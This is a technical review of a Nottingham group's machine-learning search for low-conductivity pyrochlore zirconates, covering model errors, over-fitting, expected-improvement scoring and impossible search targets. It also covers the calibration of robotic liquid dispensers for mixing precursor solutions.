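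Samarium zirconate accounted for much of the error in the September comparison. Its predicted conductivity was 55% too low, an error of about 1.1 W/mK, while the average error was 11%. The group had also fixed the kernel's settings at 1.0 instead of letting the software fit them to the data. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a well-tuned Gaussian process could perform.

The R² of −1.255 may be a mistake. The mean and standard deviation of the errors in the preprint imply a value of about −0.12, and the same calculation reproduces the R² of the other three models almost exactly. Either value means that the Gaussian process did worse than guessing the mean for every material. But when Chowdhury and colleagues compared the models' errors material by material, they found no statistically significant difference between the Gaussian process and either random forest, and only the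 graph network clearly differed from the other models.

### How the graph network represents a crystal

*Crystal Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xie and Grossman, 2017) introduced the crystal graph neural network, which takes a list of atoms and their neighbours as input instead of a few averages. Each atom in the crystal's repeating unit becomes a node, and each bond becomes a link between two nodes. Each node starts with numbers describing its element, such as its electronegativity (how strongly its atoms attract electrons) and number of outer electrons.

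The network then updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, a step called convolution. After one round, the numbers for a zirconium atom also reflect the oxygen atoms around it, and further rounds bring in more distant atoms. A pooling step averages the nodes' numbers into one list for the whole crystal, and the final layers turn that list into a prediction.

The Nottingham version has three convolution layers and describes each atom by nine properties. It links atoms less than 3 ångströms apart, with at most 12 links per atom. If a neighbour lies outside the repeating unit, the software links to the matching atom on the opposite side of the unit.

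The network needs a file that gives a position for every atom, and few such files exist for pyrochlores with mixed metals. Chowdhury and colleagues generated theirs from a file for europium zirconate:

1. They used a formula based on the average atomic radii to estimate the size of the new material's repeating unit.
2. They worked out how many atoms of each element belonged on its 16 A sites and 16 B sites. A one-third share comes to 5.33 atoms, so the software rounded some elements up and others down at random.
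3. They shuffled the atoms among the A sites and among the B sites, and wrote the result to a new file.

The files are therefore approximations. In a real crystal, atoms of different sizes push their neighbours slightly out of place, and the files omit these shifts. Calculating the positions from quantum mechanics would probably have been more accurate, but the group judged that it would take too much time and computing power.

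The group also left bond lengths out of the network's inputs because they are hard to calculate for mixed crystals. Every file starts from the same template, so the pattern of neighbours should be much the same for all 21 materials. The materials differ mainly in which element is at each position. The group attributes the network's accuracy partly to spatial information, but the nine properties of each atom may account for much of it.

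### How far to trust an error of 0.029

The network's average error of 0.029 W/mK is smaller than the measurement uncertainty, which Wright and colleagues put at 0.04 to 0.07 W/mK for the 21 materials. If that uncertainty reflects random errors that differ from sample to sample, no model could predict those errors for a material it had not been trained on, and the average prediction error should be larger than 0.029 W/mK. The stated uncertainty may be cautious, or it may reflect errors common to all the samples, which a model could learn. The low prediction error may also be due to chance, or information about the left-out material may have reached the network during training.

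The small dataset adds to the doubt. Xie and Grossman trained their networks on about 2,000 to 28,000 crystals and found larger errors where they had less data. A neural network has many adjustable values, so with 20 materials it can over-fit, meaning that it fits accidents of the data as well as real patterns. The September preprint warns that the high R² suggests over-fitting.

Leave-one-out testing does not fully guard against over-fitting here, because many of the materials have similar compositions. For example, one has equal parts samarium and gadolinium on the A sites, another has equal parts europium and gadolinium, and their B sites are identical. Their conductivities are 1.47 and 1.52 W/mK. When the software leaves one out, its near-copy remains in the training set. The test therefore measures how well a model fills small gaps in one laboratory's series, which is easier than predicting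 a new kind of material.

The group tried to reduce over-fitting by enlarging the dataset. For the graph network, it made extra versions of each crystal with the atoms shuffled differently, which lowered the error to 0.024 W/mK. The group does not report in the preprint whether all versions of a material were held out of the training set together. If they were not, the network had already trained on another version of the material it was predicting.

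For the random forest, the group created nine artificial materials by blending the descriptors and conductivities of real ones and adding random noise. The error fell from 0.112 to 0.061 W/mK. However, a blend made from a material left out for testing brings some of that material's measured value back into training, so part of this improvement could be false.

Chowdhury and colleagues answer the concern about over-fitting with a result from the sparsest region of the data, where only one material has a conductivity between 1.8 and 1.95 W/mK. The graph network predicted its conductivity with an error of less than 1%, compared with 10% for the random forest and 16% for the forest with artificial data. Titanium fills 75% of the material's B sites, the largest share among the 21 materials, so the network had to go slightly beyond its other examples.

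This counts in the network's favour, and it suggests that the artificial data did not improve the forest's predictions where they most needed improving. But it is only one prediction, and several other materials in the set were made from the same elements in the same laboratory. Predicting the conductivity of materials from other laboratories, or of materials made after training, would be a stronger test.

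In the November preprint, Chowdhury and colleagues used a random forest to choose the new materials, although the graph network had a lower error. The random forest gives an uncertainty with each prediction and doesn't need a crystal file for each candidate.

### Which descriptors mattered most

The group used SHAP to find out which descriptors most influenced the forest's predictions. For each material, SHAP estimates how much each descriptor raised or lowered the prediction relative to the average. Averaging the size of these effects over all the materials gives a ranking of the descriptors.

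The mean radius and mean mass of the B atoms ranked highest, and higher values of both went with higher predicted conductivity. Higher mass of the A atoms and higher entropy went with lower conductivity. The mean A radius ranked last. When the group retrained the forest on a larger dataset that included its own zirconates, the B radius still ranked first.

SHAP describes how the model makes its predictions, not what physically causes low conductivity. In these data, a small mean B radius is largely a sign of titanium, but adding more titanium does not always lower the conductivity, as the ranking might suggest. The material that the group removed as an outlier has only titanium on its B sites, and it has the smallest mean B radius and the highest conductivity of all 22. Wright and colleagues varied the titanium share in one series and found the lowest conductivity at about 25%, so the benefit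 seems to come from mixing titanium with larger atoms.

The entropy result also needs care because entropy and size disorder tend to rise together in these pyrochlores, so entropy may partly stand in for size disorder, the missing descriptor. In a later study of rare-earth niobates and tantalates, *Short-Range Order and Origin of the Low Thermal Conductivity* (2021), Wright's team found that conductivity rose very slightly with mixing entropy, with a correlation of 0.13.

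The ranking shows a mismatch between the training data and the materials the Nottingham group wanted. Every candidate has only zirconium on its B sites, so the two most influential descriptors have the same values for all of them. The forest's predictions can therefore differ between candidates only through A radius, A mass and entropy, which had less influence.

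## Choosing the next composition to make

Testing a prediction from the random forest requires making, firing and measuring a sample, so the Nottingham group needed a rule for choosing which compositions to make. In the November preprint, Chowdhury and colleagues based that rule on the forest's predictions and uncertainties. In two rounds, they made four new compositions. Two were pyrochlores that conducted heat about as well as similar known materials, and the other two were mixtures of pyrochlore and fluorite.

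### Active learning and Bayesian optimisation

Active learning is sometimes used only to improve a model. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a study of high-entropy alloys in which a model trained on a selected 27% of the data reached 95% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a random forest trained on 80% of the same data.

Bayesian optimisation is a form of active learning with the narrower aim of finding the best value of a property in as few experiments as possible. It combines a surrogate model (here the random forest) with an acquisition function, a formula that turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a single score (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026, *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*).

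The group's version has ten steps:

1. The researchers gather and prepare the training data.
2. The software trains the random forest.
3. The researchers set the range that each descriptor may take.
4. The software picks random combinations of descriptors within those ranges, and the forest predicts a conductivity and an uncertainty for each.
5. The software calculates the expected improvement of each combination.
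6. It uses those scores to decide which part of the ranges to try next.
7. It repeats the scoring a set number of times and keeps the combination with the highest score, which becomes the target.
8. It generates recipes at random, and the two that come closest to the target go forward.
9. The researchers make both materials and measure their thermal conductivity.
10. They add the results to the training data and start the next round.

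Steps 4 to 7 form a small loop inside the large one. They need only a computer, so the software can score many combinations before anyone makes a sample.

### Exploration and exploitation

Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, define exploration as sampling where uncertainty is high, and exploitation as sampling where an improvement on the current best is likely. In a search for ceramics, exploration might mean trying a rare earth that no earlier sample contained, and exploitation might mean changing the proportions in the best known recipe by a few per cent. A search that only exploits can settle on a recipe that is better than similar ones but miss a much better one elsewhere, while one that only explores uses many experiments on recipes with little promise.

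The right balance between exploration and exploitation depends on the consequences of a poor result. *Bayesian optimization for materials design* (2015) recommends more exploration when searching for an optimum than when every trial needs to produce a good result. Making a poor ceramic sample takes work, but measuring it still improves the model.

Chowdhury and colleagues considered three acquisition functions:

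- **Probability of improvement** is the chance that a candidate beats the best result so far. It ignores the size of the gain, so it tends towards exploitation.
- **Expected improvement** takes the size of the gain into account as well.
- **Upper confidence bound** adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction. Where lower values are better, the software subtracts it instead.

The Nottingham team chose expected improvement because it balances exploration and exploitation. They support a balanced approach by citing a search of 554 alloys for high melting temperatures, which also used a random forest. In that search, acquisition functions that mixed the two found the best alloy in the fewest experiments.

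### How expected improvement scores a candidate

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) derives expected improvement from a thought experiment in which the researchers can make one more sample. Their gain is the amount by which its conductivity falls below the lowest so far, or zero if it does not, because they can keep the earlier material. They cannot know this gain in advance, so they average it over the range of values that the model predicts, and that average is the expected improvement.

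When the prediction follows a bell curve, that average has an exact formula. For a property where lower is better, it is:

EI = (best − μ − ξ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (best − μ − ξ) ÷ σ

Here, best is the lowest conductivity measured so far, μ is the predicted conductivity, and σ is the uncertainty. Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. ξ is the margin by which a candidate must beat the best result before the gain counts. When ξ is zero, Φ(z) is the chance that the candidate beats the best result.

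scikit-optimize's *Source code for skopt.acquisition*, which implements this formula in a Python library, labels the first term "exploit" and the second "explore". The first grows as the predicted conductivity falls, and the second generally grows with the uncertainty. According to the documentation of another Python package, bayesian-optimization's *bayes_opt.acquisition.ExpectedImprovement*, a higher ξ shifts the balance towards exploration.

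Three invented candidates show how the score behaves when ξ is zero and the best value so far is 1.36 W/mK, the lowest in the training data. A material predicted at 1.30 W/mK with an uncertainty of 0.05 scores 0.063. One predicted at 1.60 with an uncertainty of 0.30 scores 0.036, because there is a fair chance that its true value is well below 1.36. The same prediction with an uncertainty of 0.05 scores almost zero.

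A bell curve poorly describes the predictions of a small random forest. No tree can predict less than the lowest training value, so averaging the improvement directly over the ten trees would give zero for every candidate. The formula gives a positive score only because the tail of the bell curve extends below 1.36, and the size of that tail depends on how much the trees' predictions differ. Nair and Foppa (2026) warn in *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* that such uncertainty estimates may be unreliable when a search starts from very little data.

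### The limits of the search

The software could look for targets only within these ranges, which Chowdhury and colleagues set in advance:

| Descriptor | Lowest | Highest | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean A radius (ångströms) | 0.985 | 1.16 | Ytterbium to lanthanum |
| Mean A mass (atomic mass units) | 138.9 | 173.0 | Lanthanum to ytterbium |
| Mean B radius (ångströms) | 0.72 | 0.72 | Zirconium only |
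| Mean B mass (atomic mass units) | 91.2 | 91.2 | Zirconium only |
| Entropy | 0 | 3 | Slightly above the highest value in the data, 2.93 |

The group left yttrium out of these ranges. Its atoms are about the size of holmium's but much lighter, at 88.9 atomic mass units, so including it would have extended the mass range far below lanthanum's mass. The software could then have combined masses and radii that no real mixture has.

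Even without yttrium, the search ranges still let mean mass and mean radius vary independently, which allows combinations that no mixture can have, such as the mass of ytterbium with the radius of lanthanum. From lanthanum to ytterbium, atoms get smaller as they get heavier, so a mixture's mean mass largely determines its mean radius.

The entropy range has a similar flaw. The material with an entropy of 2.93 has seven rare earths on its A sites and three metals on its B sites. With zirconium alone on the B sites and at most five rare earths on the A sites, the group's measure cannot exceed about 1.6, so nearly half the permitted range is unattainable.

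The ranges also contain no rule about crystal structure, so the software could have chosen a target well inside the fluorite region.

### Turning a target back into a recipe

Chowdhury and colleagues used brute force to turn the target descriptors produced by the search into a formula a chemist could use. Their software generated many random formulas with zirconium on the B sites, calculated the descriptors of each and measured how far they were from the target. The group allowed at most five rare earths on the A sites to limit cost and simplify production.

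The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to several descriptors:

D = √[Σ (Fc − Ft)²]

Fc is a descriptor of the random formula, and Ft is the same descriptor of the target. The preprint omits the squares from the distance equation, presumably by mistake. The descriptors also need a common scale, or a difference of one mass unit would outweigh any difference in radius. Dividing each difference by the width of its search range gives distances of 0.38 and 0.30 for the first two recipes, close to the published 0.376 and 0.301.

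The table shows both targets and the resulting recipes. Shares are percentages of the A sites, and one total is 101% because of rounding.

| | A sites | Mean radius (ångströms) | Mean mass (units) | Entropy | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target, round one** | – | 1.105 | 149.3 | 2.43 | – |
| Recipe 1 | 29% lanthanum, 36% neodymium, 36% gadolinium | 1.104 | 147.4 | 1.30 | Pyrochlore |
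| Recipe 2 | 33% lanthanum, 26% neodymium, 15% gadolinium, 15% holmium, 11% ytterbium | 1.094 | 149.6 | 1.56 | Pyrochlore |
| **Target, round two** | – | 1.090 | 171.4 | 1.12 | – |
| Recipe 3 | 43% lanthanum, 5% neodymium, 5% gadolinium, 9% dysprosium, 38% ytterbium | 1.073 | 155.3 | 1.30 | Pyrochlore and fluorite |
| Recipe 4 | 45% lanthanum, 5% neodymium, 5% holmium, 10% dysprosium, 35% ytterbium | 1.076 | 154.8 | 1.31 | Pyrochlore and fluorite |

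In round one, entropy accounts for nearly all of the distance between the target and the recipes. An entropy of 2.43 would require about twelve rare earths in equal shares, but recipes are limited to five. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the gap to this limit and suggest removing it. An unfinished note in the preprint proposes dropping entropy from the main searches instead.

### Round one: two pyrochlores

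X-ray measurements showed that both materials from round one were single-phase pyrochlores. After correction for pores, thermal conductivity was 2.03 W/mK for recipe 1 and 1.90 W/mK for recipe 2. The model had predicted 2.009 W/mK for both, which was about 1% too low for recipe 1 and 6% too high for recipe 2. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the model is accurate for completely new compositions.

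The evidence for that is weaker than the small errors suggest. The model predicted 2.009 W/mK for the target, and the preprint applies that prediction to both recipes even though their descriptors differ from the target's. Zirconium-only pyrochlores also tend to have similar conductivities. The three in the training data average 2.08 W/mK, and predicting that average for both recipes would have given errors of 0.05 and 0.18 W/mK. The model's errors were smaller, at 0.02 and 0.11 W/mK, but the comparison covers only two materials.

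Each result also comes from a single pellet. For recipe 2, the thermal diffusivity (how quickly a temperature change spreads through the sample) has a standard deviation of 7%. That corresponds to about 0.13 W/mK in the conductivity, compared with the 0.005 given in the preprint. The difference between the two recipes could therefore be mostly measurement scatter. It is in the expected direction, though, since recipe 2 has more size disorder on its A sites (about 5.8%, compared with about 3.9% for recipe 1).

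Neither material comes near the lowest value in the training data, 1.36 W/mK. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the training materials with such low values all contain titanium, which the group excluded from its recipes. Recipe 2 is a slight improvement on the three zirconium-only materials.

### Did the search favour exploration?

Chowdhury and colleagues explain the ordinary conductivities differently. Their training data contain few materials between 1.8 and 2.0 W/mK, so they think the acquisition function probably favoured exploration over exploitation.

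However, expected improvement depends on the model's uncertainty about a combination of radius, mass and entropy, and that uncertainty can be high whatever the material's conductivity. A gap in the measured conductivities is therefore not enough by itself to direct the search there. A simpler explanation is that titanium was excluded, so the forest had no example of a zirconium-only material with a low conductivity and had little to exploit.

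The formula in the preprint raises a further doubt. The following check is this report's own and remains unconfirmed. As printed, the formula is:

EI = (max − μ − ξ)Φ(z) − σφ(z), with z = (max − μ − ξ) ÷ σ

The preprint's formula for the score starts from the highest known conductivity instead of the lowest, as in the textbook version, and subtracts the uncertainty term instead of adding it. The use of the maximum is probably not a typesetting error, because the preprint's explanation of the symbols also refers to it. But the preprint's text describes the score as rising with uncertainty, which agrees with the textbook.

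The score published for the first target, 0.1216, gives a way to test the two versions. The highest value kept in the training data appears to be 2.29 W/mK, and the predicted conductivity was 2.009. The preprint does not give the uncertainty, so the calculation assumes 0.35 W/mK, with ξ at zero:

- **As printed, with a maximum of 2.29:** 0.281 × 0.789 − 0.35 × 0.289 = 0.12
- **Textbook version, with a best value of 1.36:** −0.649 × 0.032 + 0.35 × 0.071 = 0.004

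The match with the printed formula is weak evidence on its own, because 0.35 is a value that makes the formula fit. The mismatch with the textbook version is stronger evidence. Predictions that lie between 1.36 and 2.29 and average 2.009 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.43, and even at that limit the textbook score is only 0.012, a tenth of the published figure.

The score of 0.1216 could also have come from the textbook formula if the group's code used the best zirconium-only material, at 2.04 W/mK, as its starting point and the uncertainty was 0.26. This reading also fits round two, where the published score was 0.0054 and recipe 2 had lowered the best zirconium-only value to 1.90. The textbook formula would then require an uncertainty of 0.14, while the printed formula would require about 0.38, roughly the most that the trees could disagree. However, the preprint doesn't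 mention such a starting point. The group's code, which the preprint describes as public, could show which formula and starting point were used.

If the code does match the printed formula, the paper's explanation cannot be right. Of the two invented candidates predicted at 1.60 W/mK, the printed formula gives 0.69 to the one with the smaller uncertainty and 0.67 to the other, whereas the textbook formula ranks them the other way round. The software would have favoured materials with less uncertain predictions, so the search would have explored less than the group intended. It would also have counted any conductivity below 2.29 W/mK as an improvement, a threshold that is very easy to meet. The two measurements from round one would still be valid, but they would provide little evidence of how well expected improvement works.

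### Round two: a target that no mixture can meet

The second target combined a mean A radius of 1.0898 ångströms with a mean A mass of 171.4 units. Chowdhury and colleagues remark that the mass is much higher than in round one. A second check made for this report suggests that no mixture of the permitted rare earths has both values.

Heavier rare earths are smaller. A mean mass of 171.4 units requires almost pure ytterbium, such as 95% ytterbium with 5% lanthanum, which would have a mean radius of about 0.99 ångströms. A mixture of 60% lanthanum and 40% ytterbium has the target radius but a mean mass of only about 153 units. This is the greatest mass possible at that radius because the mixture combines the largest permitted atoms with the heaviest, so adding other permitted elements would only lower it. The round-one target was just within this limit, with a mean mass of 149.3 units against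 a maximum of 149.7 at its radius.

A random forest can easily lead to such a target. In Wright and colleagues' data, no material has a mean A mass above about 158 units. A tree trained on those data has no cut-off beyond that point, so it makes the same prediction at 158 units as at 171. Unless the group had already added heavier samples to the training data, the forest's predictions gave the software no reason to choose 158 over the impossible 171.

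The matching step then had to find the nearest real recipe, but even the nearest ones were not close. Recipes 3 and 4 lie 0.48 and 0.50 from their target, on the scale that roughly reproduces the published distances for round one. Both are about 80% lanthanum and ytterbium, the pair that brings a mixture closest to the impossible mass. The forest's prediction of 2.092 W/mK for the target is therefore little evidence of how either recipe would perform.

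### Why the second pair came out as mixtures

X-ray measurements found both pyrochlore and fluorite in recipes 3 and 4, although their radius ratios, 1.491 and 1.494, had indicated pyrochlore.

Chowdhury and colleagues suspect both the unequal shares, which may weaken the radius-ratio rule, and the very small amounts of some elements, which make up only 5% of the A sites. The firing conditions may also have contributed. The group had designed its heat treatment, six hours at 1,600 °C, to produce dense pyrochlore from gadolinium zirconate, and this treatment may not suit a mixture dominated by lanthanum and ytterbium. Wright and colleagues fired their samples for four times as long.

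The range of atomic sizes is another likely factor. A material made mostly from lanthanum and ytterbium could separate into lanthanum-rich pyrochlore and ytterbium-rich fluorite. The size disorder on the A sites is about 7.5% in both recipes, well above that of the round-one materials. No experiment in the preprint distinguishes between these causes, and more than one may have contributed.

The group could not calculate thermal conductivity for either material because its methods for finding heat capacity and density assume a single phase. It measured thermal diffusivity, which ranged from 0.46 to 0.66 square millimetres per second, compared with 0.84 and 0.73 in round one. Lower diffusivity usually goes with lower conductivity, so the materials may be good insulators. But two pellets of recipe 3 gave 0.46 and 0.66, a wider gap than between the two recipes. Chowdhury and colleagues accept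 that the low values may come from the mixture of phases and do not credit them to active learning.

### More data, worse predictions

After round one, the group added recipes 1 and 2 to the training data and tested the forest again. Its mean absolute error rose from 0.102 to 0.136 W/mK, and R² fell from 0.836 to 0.709. The predictions clustered around two values, roughly 1.6 and 2.1 W/mK, and their uncertainty increased for some materials.

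The two new materials are unlikely to account for the whole change. An average error of 0.102 W/mK over 21 materials totals 2.1 W/mK, while 0.136 over 23 totals 3.1. Unless the errors for the new materials averaged about 0.5 W/mK, the forest's predictions for the original ones must have become worse. Some of the change may be chance, because the forest has only ten trees and adding rows changes every random draw used to build them. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that there are too few data to identify a good area to explore, and that the high original score may have reflected over-fitting.

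The group also had 19 samples of its own that the search had not chosen, from four series of zirconates: lanthanum–gadolinium, lanthanum–yttrium, lanthanum–ytterbium and lanthanum–gadolinium–yttrium. Adding them nearly doubled the data and supplied many more of the zirconium-only materials it had lacked. Yet R² fell considerably further, and the forest was no more accurate for zirconates than for other materials. It predicted 2.107 W/mK for one lanthanum–gadolinium–yttrium zirconate whose measured value was 1.684.

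Removing four samples with high conductivities made little difference. By the radius-ratio rule, three of the four should be fluorites, and the fourth, gadolinium zirconate, is close to the boundary. The enlarged dataset may therefore have mixed two crystal structures, and none of the five descriptors specifies a material's structure.

One of the 19 samples, the lanthanum–ytterbium zirconate with 40% ytterbium, had a conductivity of 1.506 W/mK, much lower than either pyrochlore from round one. The preprint does not report whether it was a single phase, so it may have the same defect as recipes 3 and 4. Still, varying the share of one element produced a lower value than the algorithm's search did. Nair and Foppa say that researchers often leave open whether active learning does better than choices based on human knowledge or simple rules. The Nottingham study included no such controlled comparison.

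### What could improve the next rounds

Chowdhury and colleagues propose excluding recipes likely to form two phases by avoiding shares below 10% and perhaps narrowing the permitted range of radius ratios. Either change could have ruled out recipes 3 and 4, but neither seems sufficient. A 10% minimum would still allow a plain mixture of 60% lanthanum and 40% ytterbium. A minimum ratio of 1.50 would exclude both failed recipes, but also gadolinium zirconate and, narrowly, samarium zirconate, which Wright and colleagues made as a single-phase pyrochlore.

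In the group's September preprint, Chowdhury and colleagues had used a simple phase descriptor that gave each material a 1 for pyrochlore or a 0 for fluorite, according to the 1.46 rule. The descriptor would not have helped in round two, because both recipes would have received a 1.

A limit on size disorder would address the likely cause more directly. But size disorder on the A sites is one of the few ways the group can lower thermal conductivity, so the best recipes may lie close to the point where the material separates into two phases, and a strict limit could exclude them.

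A more flexible approach is to estimate the risk for each candidate. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe methods that train a second model to predict whether an experiment will produce a usable result, then combine that probability with the acquisition score. Suppose a candidate has an expected improvement of 0.036 but only a 30% chance of forming a single phase. Multiplying the two gives 0.011, so a safer candidate with a score of 0.02 would be made first. Failed samples would also become useful. Recipes 3 and 4 gave no conductivity values for the conductivity model, but they could have helped train a phase model to predict where mixtures occur.

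Another laboratory has already built phase identification into its loop. In *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning*, Chang, Amsler and colleagues (2026) heated stripes of thin oxide films with a laser and scanned each stripe with X-rays. Software identified the crystal phases, updated a map of where each one forms and chose the conditions for the next stripe. Scientists could add or remove target phases during the run. Each stripe covers a range of temperatures, so it provides many results at once. The Nottingham group has to make a separate pellet for each recipe, so its phase map would fill in much more slowly.

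The software could avoid the impossible target more simply by generating its random recipes first, instead of in step 8, and calculating the expected improvement of each one directly. Every candidate would then be a real mixture with no more than five rare earths, and the group could apply any rule about small shares or size disorder before scoring. The prediction would also be for the material that the researchers actually make. Nair and Foppa call this pool-based active learning and recommend checking that candidates are physically valid and practical to make.

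Chowdhury and colleagues also say they need more rounds to learn whether the system can efficiently lower thermal conductivity or improve the model. Two rounds are few for the field. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe one search that produced high-quality strontium titanate films after 44 growth runs, and another that found conditions for fast carbon nanotube growth in about 100 experiments. At two recipes per round, the Nottingham group would need 22 rounds to reach 44 samples. How soon it could get there depends largely on how much of the mixing and firing the robots can take over.

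## Measuring and mixing the liquid ingredients by robot

Making a chosen recipe starts with metal salts dissolved in water. In the manual procedure that Chowdhury and colleagues describe, researchers mix rare-earth nitrates and zirconium acetate with deionised water in the proportions the recipe requires. They add citric acid to keep the particles of the resulting powder small, then heat the mixture to turn it into an oxide. The robotic system also begins with a precursor solution. The university does not list the ingredients in its statement, carried by AZoRobotics, so the manual procedure is the best guide to the liquids the robot would have to handle.

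### Why the metals go in as dissolved salts

The usual alternative is to mix oxide powders, as Wright and colleagues did for the samples in the training data. Even a fine grain of lanthanum oxide, a cube one micrometre across, contains about 24 billion lanthanum atoms, which have to spread through the neighbouring grains before the crystal has the same composition throughout. This is slow even at 1,600 °C. In a solution, the metal ions move separately among the water molecules, so stirring can mix the elements almost atom by atom.

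Long milling can make powders more even. *Machine Learning Guided Discovery of Corundum High Entropy Oxides* (2026) reports making 16 compositions from powders and trying 120 hours of milling before firing for one of them. Twelve of the 16 were also made from dissolved salts, but no suitable rhodium salt could be bought for the other four. Suitable rare-earth salts can be bought. The recipe in *A statistical understanding of oxygen vacancies in distorted high-entropy oxides* (2025), for example, dissolves nitrates of neodymium, samarium and gadolinium in water.

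A solution stays evenly mixed only while every metal remains dissolved. If one metal settles out early, it forms its own grains, and the solution loses some of its advantage over powders. For a related method that turns metal salts and citric acid into a gel, *Comparison between upconversion response of Er3+ sensitised with Yb3+* (2024) treats any cloudiness in the gel as a sign of error. A robot would need a camera or another sensor to detect cloudiness.

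### Calibrating a dispenser with a balance

A dispenser controls a movement, such as how far a plunger travels, and the volume follows from that. To find out how much liquid a given movement delivers, operators command a volume, weigh what comes out and divide the mass by the liquid's density. They repeat this, often about ten times, at each of several volumes and calculate two figures:

Bias = (mean delivered volume − commanded volume) ÷ commanded volume

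Scatter = standard deviation of the delivered volumes ÷ mean delivered volume

Bias is the part of the error that recurs every time, so the software can cancel it by adjusting the command. Scatter varies unpredictably from one dose to the next, so no fixed adjustment can remove it. For example, *PANDA* (2024), a self-driving laboratory for polymer films, had a typical error of 7.8 microlitres (µL, thousandths of a millilitre) before calibration. A linear correction to the commands reduced this to 2.8 µL, but the scatter stayed at 2.3 µL and made up most of the remaining error.

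Several groups have published such figures for low-cost or open systems. In *Commit: Digital pipette*, Yoshikawa, Angers and colleagues (2025) tested a motorised pipette that a robotic arm can grip, so it is a useful comparison for a laboratory built around two arms. In *Low-Cost Autonomous Liquid Handling*, Ayeche, Sid and colleagues (2026) converted a 3D printer into a liquid handler called RAINBOT. *PANDA-film* (2026) used a commercial robotic pipette at a volume below its specified range.

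| System | Commanded volume | Bias | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital pipette | 10 mL | −0.09% | 0.10% |
| Digital pipette | 1 mL | −0.49% | 0.58% |
| RAINBOT | 1 mL | −1.2% | 1.1% |
| RAINBOT | 0.5 mL | −0.3% | 2.1% |
| RAINBOT | 0.1 mL | +3.2% | 7.9% |
| PANDA-film | 0.01 mL | −3% | About 8% |

Percentage errors generally grow as the dose shrinks, so accuracy should be reported with the volume. The digital pipette was well within the international standard for pipettes, which allows a bias of 0.6% and a scatter of 0.3% at 10 mL. Yoshikawa and colleagues also compared it with four experienced people. They found no significant difference in consistency at 0.2 and 1 mL, but the robot was more consistent at 5 mL.

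Averages can also hide failures. During one day of RAINBOT's tests, Ayeche and colleagues repeated and replaced four of the 21 measurements because one attempt had delivered nothing, another had delivered too little, and two had used washed tips that still held water. An unattended system would need to detect bad doses like these itself, since nobody would be watching to discard them.

The university's statement gives neither figure for the Nottingham tool, and does not specify the volumes or liquids.

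### How the liquid affects the dose

Many robotic pipettes have a cushion of air between the piston and the liquid. When the piston rises, the air pressure falls and liquid flows in until the pressures balance. Quijano Velasco, Low and colleagues (2024) explain in *Optimization of liquid handling parameters for viscous liquid transfers with pipetting robots* that a thick liquid lags behind the piston, so the robot may lift the tip out too soon and draw in air. If the piston then pushes down too fast, pressure builds up and the liquid comes out uncontrollably.

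Manufacturers rate these pipettes for liquids up to about 100 times as viscous as water. Quijano Velasco and colleagues found piston speeds that kept the error within 5% for a liquid more than 1,200 times as viscous as water. Dilute nitrate solutions are much closer to water, so viscosity should matter mainly for concentrated stock solutions.

A liquid's density affects how much an air-cushion pipette draws up, because the pipette balances pressure against the liquid's weight. A pipette tuned for water can draw up too much of a lighter liquid and, by the same reasoning, may draw up too little of a dense salt solution. Density is also needed to convert weight to volume during calibration. One millilitre of a solution with a density of 1.25 grams per millilitre weighs 1.25 g, so an operator who used water's density by mistake would record 1.25 mL and needlessly adjust a tool that was working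 properly.

Drips matter most for small doses. Ayeche and colleagues estimate that a leftover drop of 5 to 20 µL changes a 100 µL dose by 5 to 20%, but a 1,000 µL dose by only 1 to 2%. Vapour from volatile liquids can expand the pipette's air cushion and push drops out of the tip. According to Science Jubilee's *Digital Pipette HTTP Syringe Tool*, the documentation for an open laboratory robot, a syringe with no air inside avoids this problem but is less accurate than a standard robotic pipette.

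Evaporation can distort the calibration as well. Water evaporated from RAINBOT's test plate at 1.6 to 1.8 milligrams a minute. Commanded doses of 100 µL averaged 96.8 µL before correcting for this loss and 103.2 µL afterwards, so the correction determined whether the tool seemed to deliver too little or too much. Evaporation also concentrates the stock solutions. At the same rate, a 100 mL bottle left open for a day would become about 2.5% stronger, and every later dose from it would contain too much metal.

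These effects make a test with different liquids more informative than a test with water alone. If a dispenser delivered 3% too little of the zirconium solution alone, the result would be a different material, whereas the same shortfall in every ingredient would only make the sample smaller. The accuracy of the composition therefore depends on how much the bias varies between the liquids in a recipe. Calibrating with the actual nitrate and acetate solutions would measure this variation directly.

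### How a dosing error changes the ceramic

Recipe 3 from the group's second round, (La₀.₄₃Nd₀.₀₅Gd₀.₀₅Dy₀.₀₉Yb₀.₃₈)₂Zr₂O₇, shows how a small error in volume affects composition. Suppose all the stock solutions have the same concentration and the rare-earth solutions total 10 mL. The formula has as many zirconium atoms as rare-earth atoms, so the zirconium solution also comes to 10 mL.

| Metal | Volume needed | Effect of a 50 µL error on the dose |
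|---|---|---|
| Lanthanum | 4.3 mL | 1.2% |
| Ytterbium | 3.8 mL | 1.3% |
| Dysprosium | 0.9 mL | 5.6% |
| Neodymium | 0.5 mL | 10% |
| Gadolinium | 0.5 mL | 10% |
| Zirconium | 10 mL | 0.5% |

An error of 50 µL would be large for a single small dose from a well-calibrated tool; RAINBOT's scatter at 0.5 mL was about 11 µL. But delivering 4.3 mL of lanthanum solution with a 1 mL pipette takes at least five strokes, and bias adds up. If each stroke were 10 µL short on average, five would be 50 µL short. Scatter partly cancels out, so scatter of 10 µL per stroke would grow to only about 22 µL over five strokes.

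The 10% error in neodymium has little effect on the overall recipe. An extra 50 µL raises neodymium's share of the A sites from 5% to about 5.5%, and the mean A radius from 1.0731 to 1.0733 ångströms. The same extra volume of lanthanum solution raises the mean radius more, to 1.0735 ångströms, because lanthanum's radius is further from the average. The lanthanum error is therefore more important for a model that uses average radius and mass, even though it is smaller in percentage terms.

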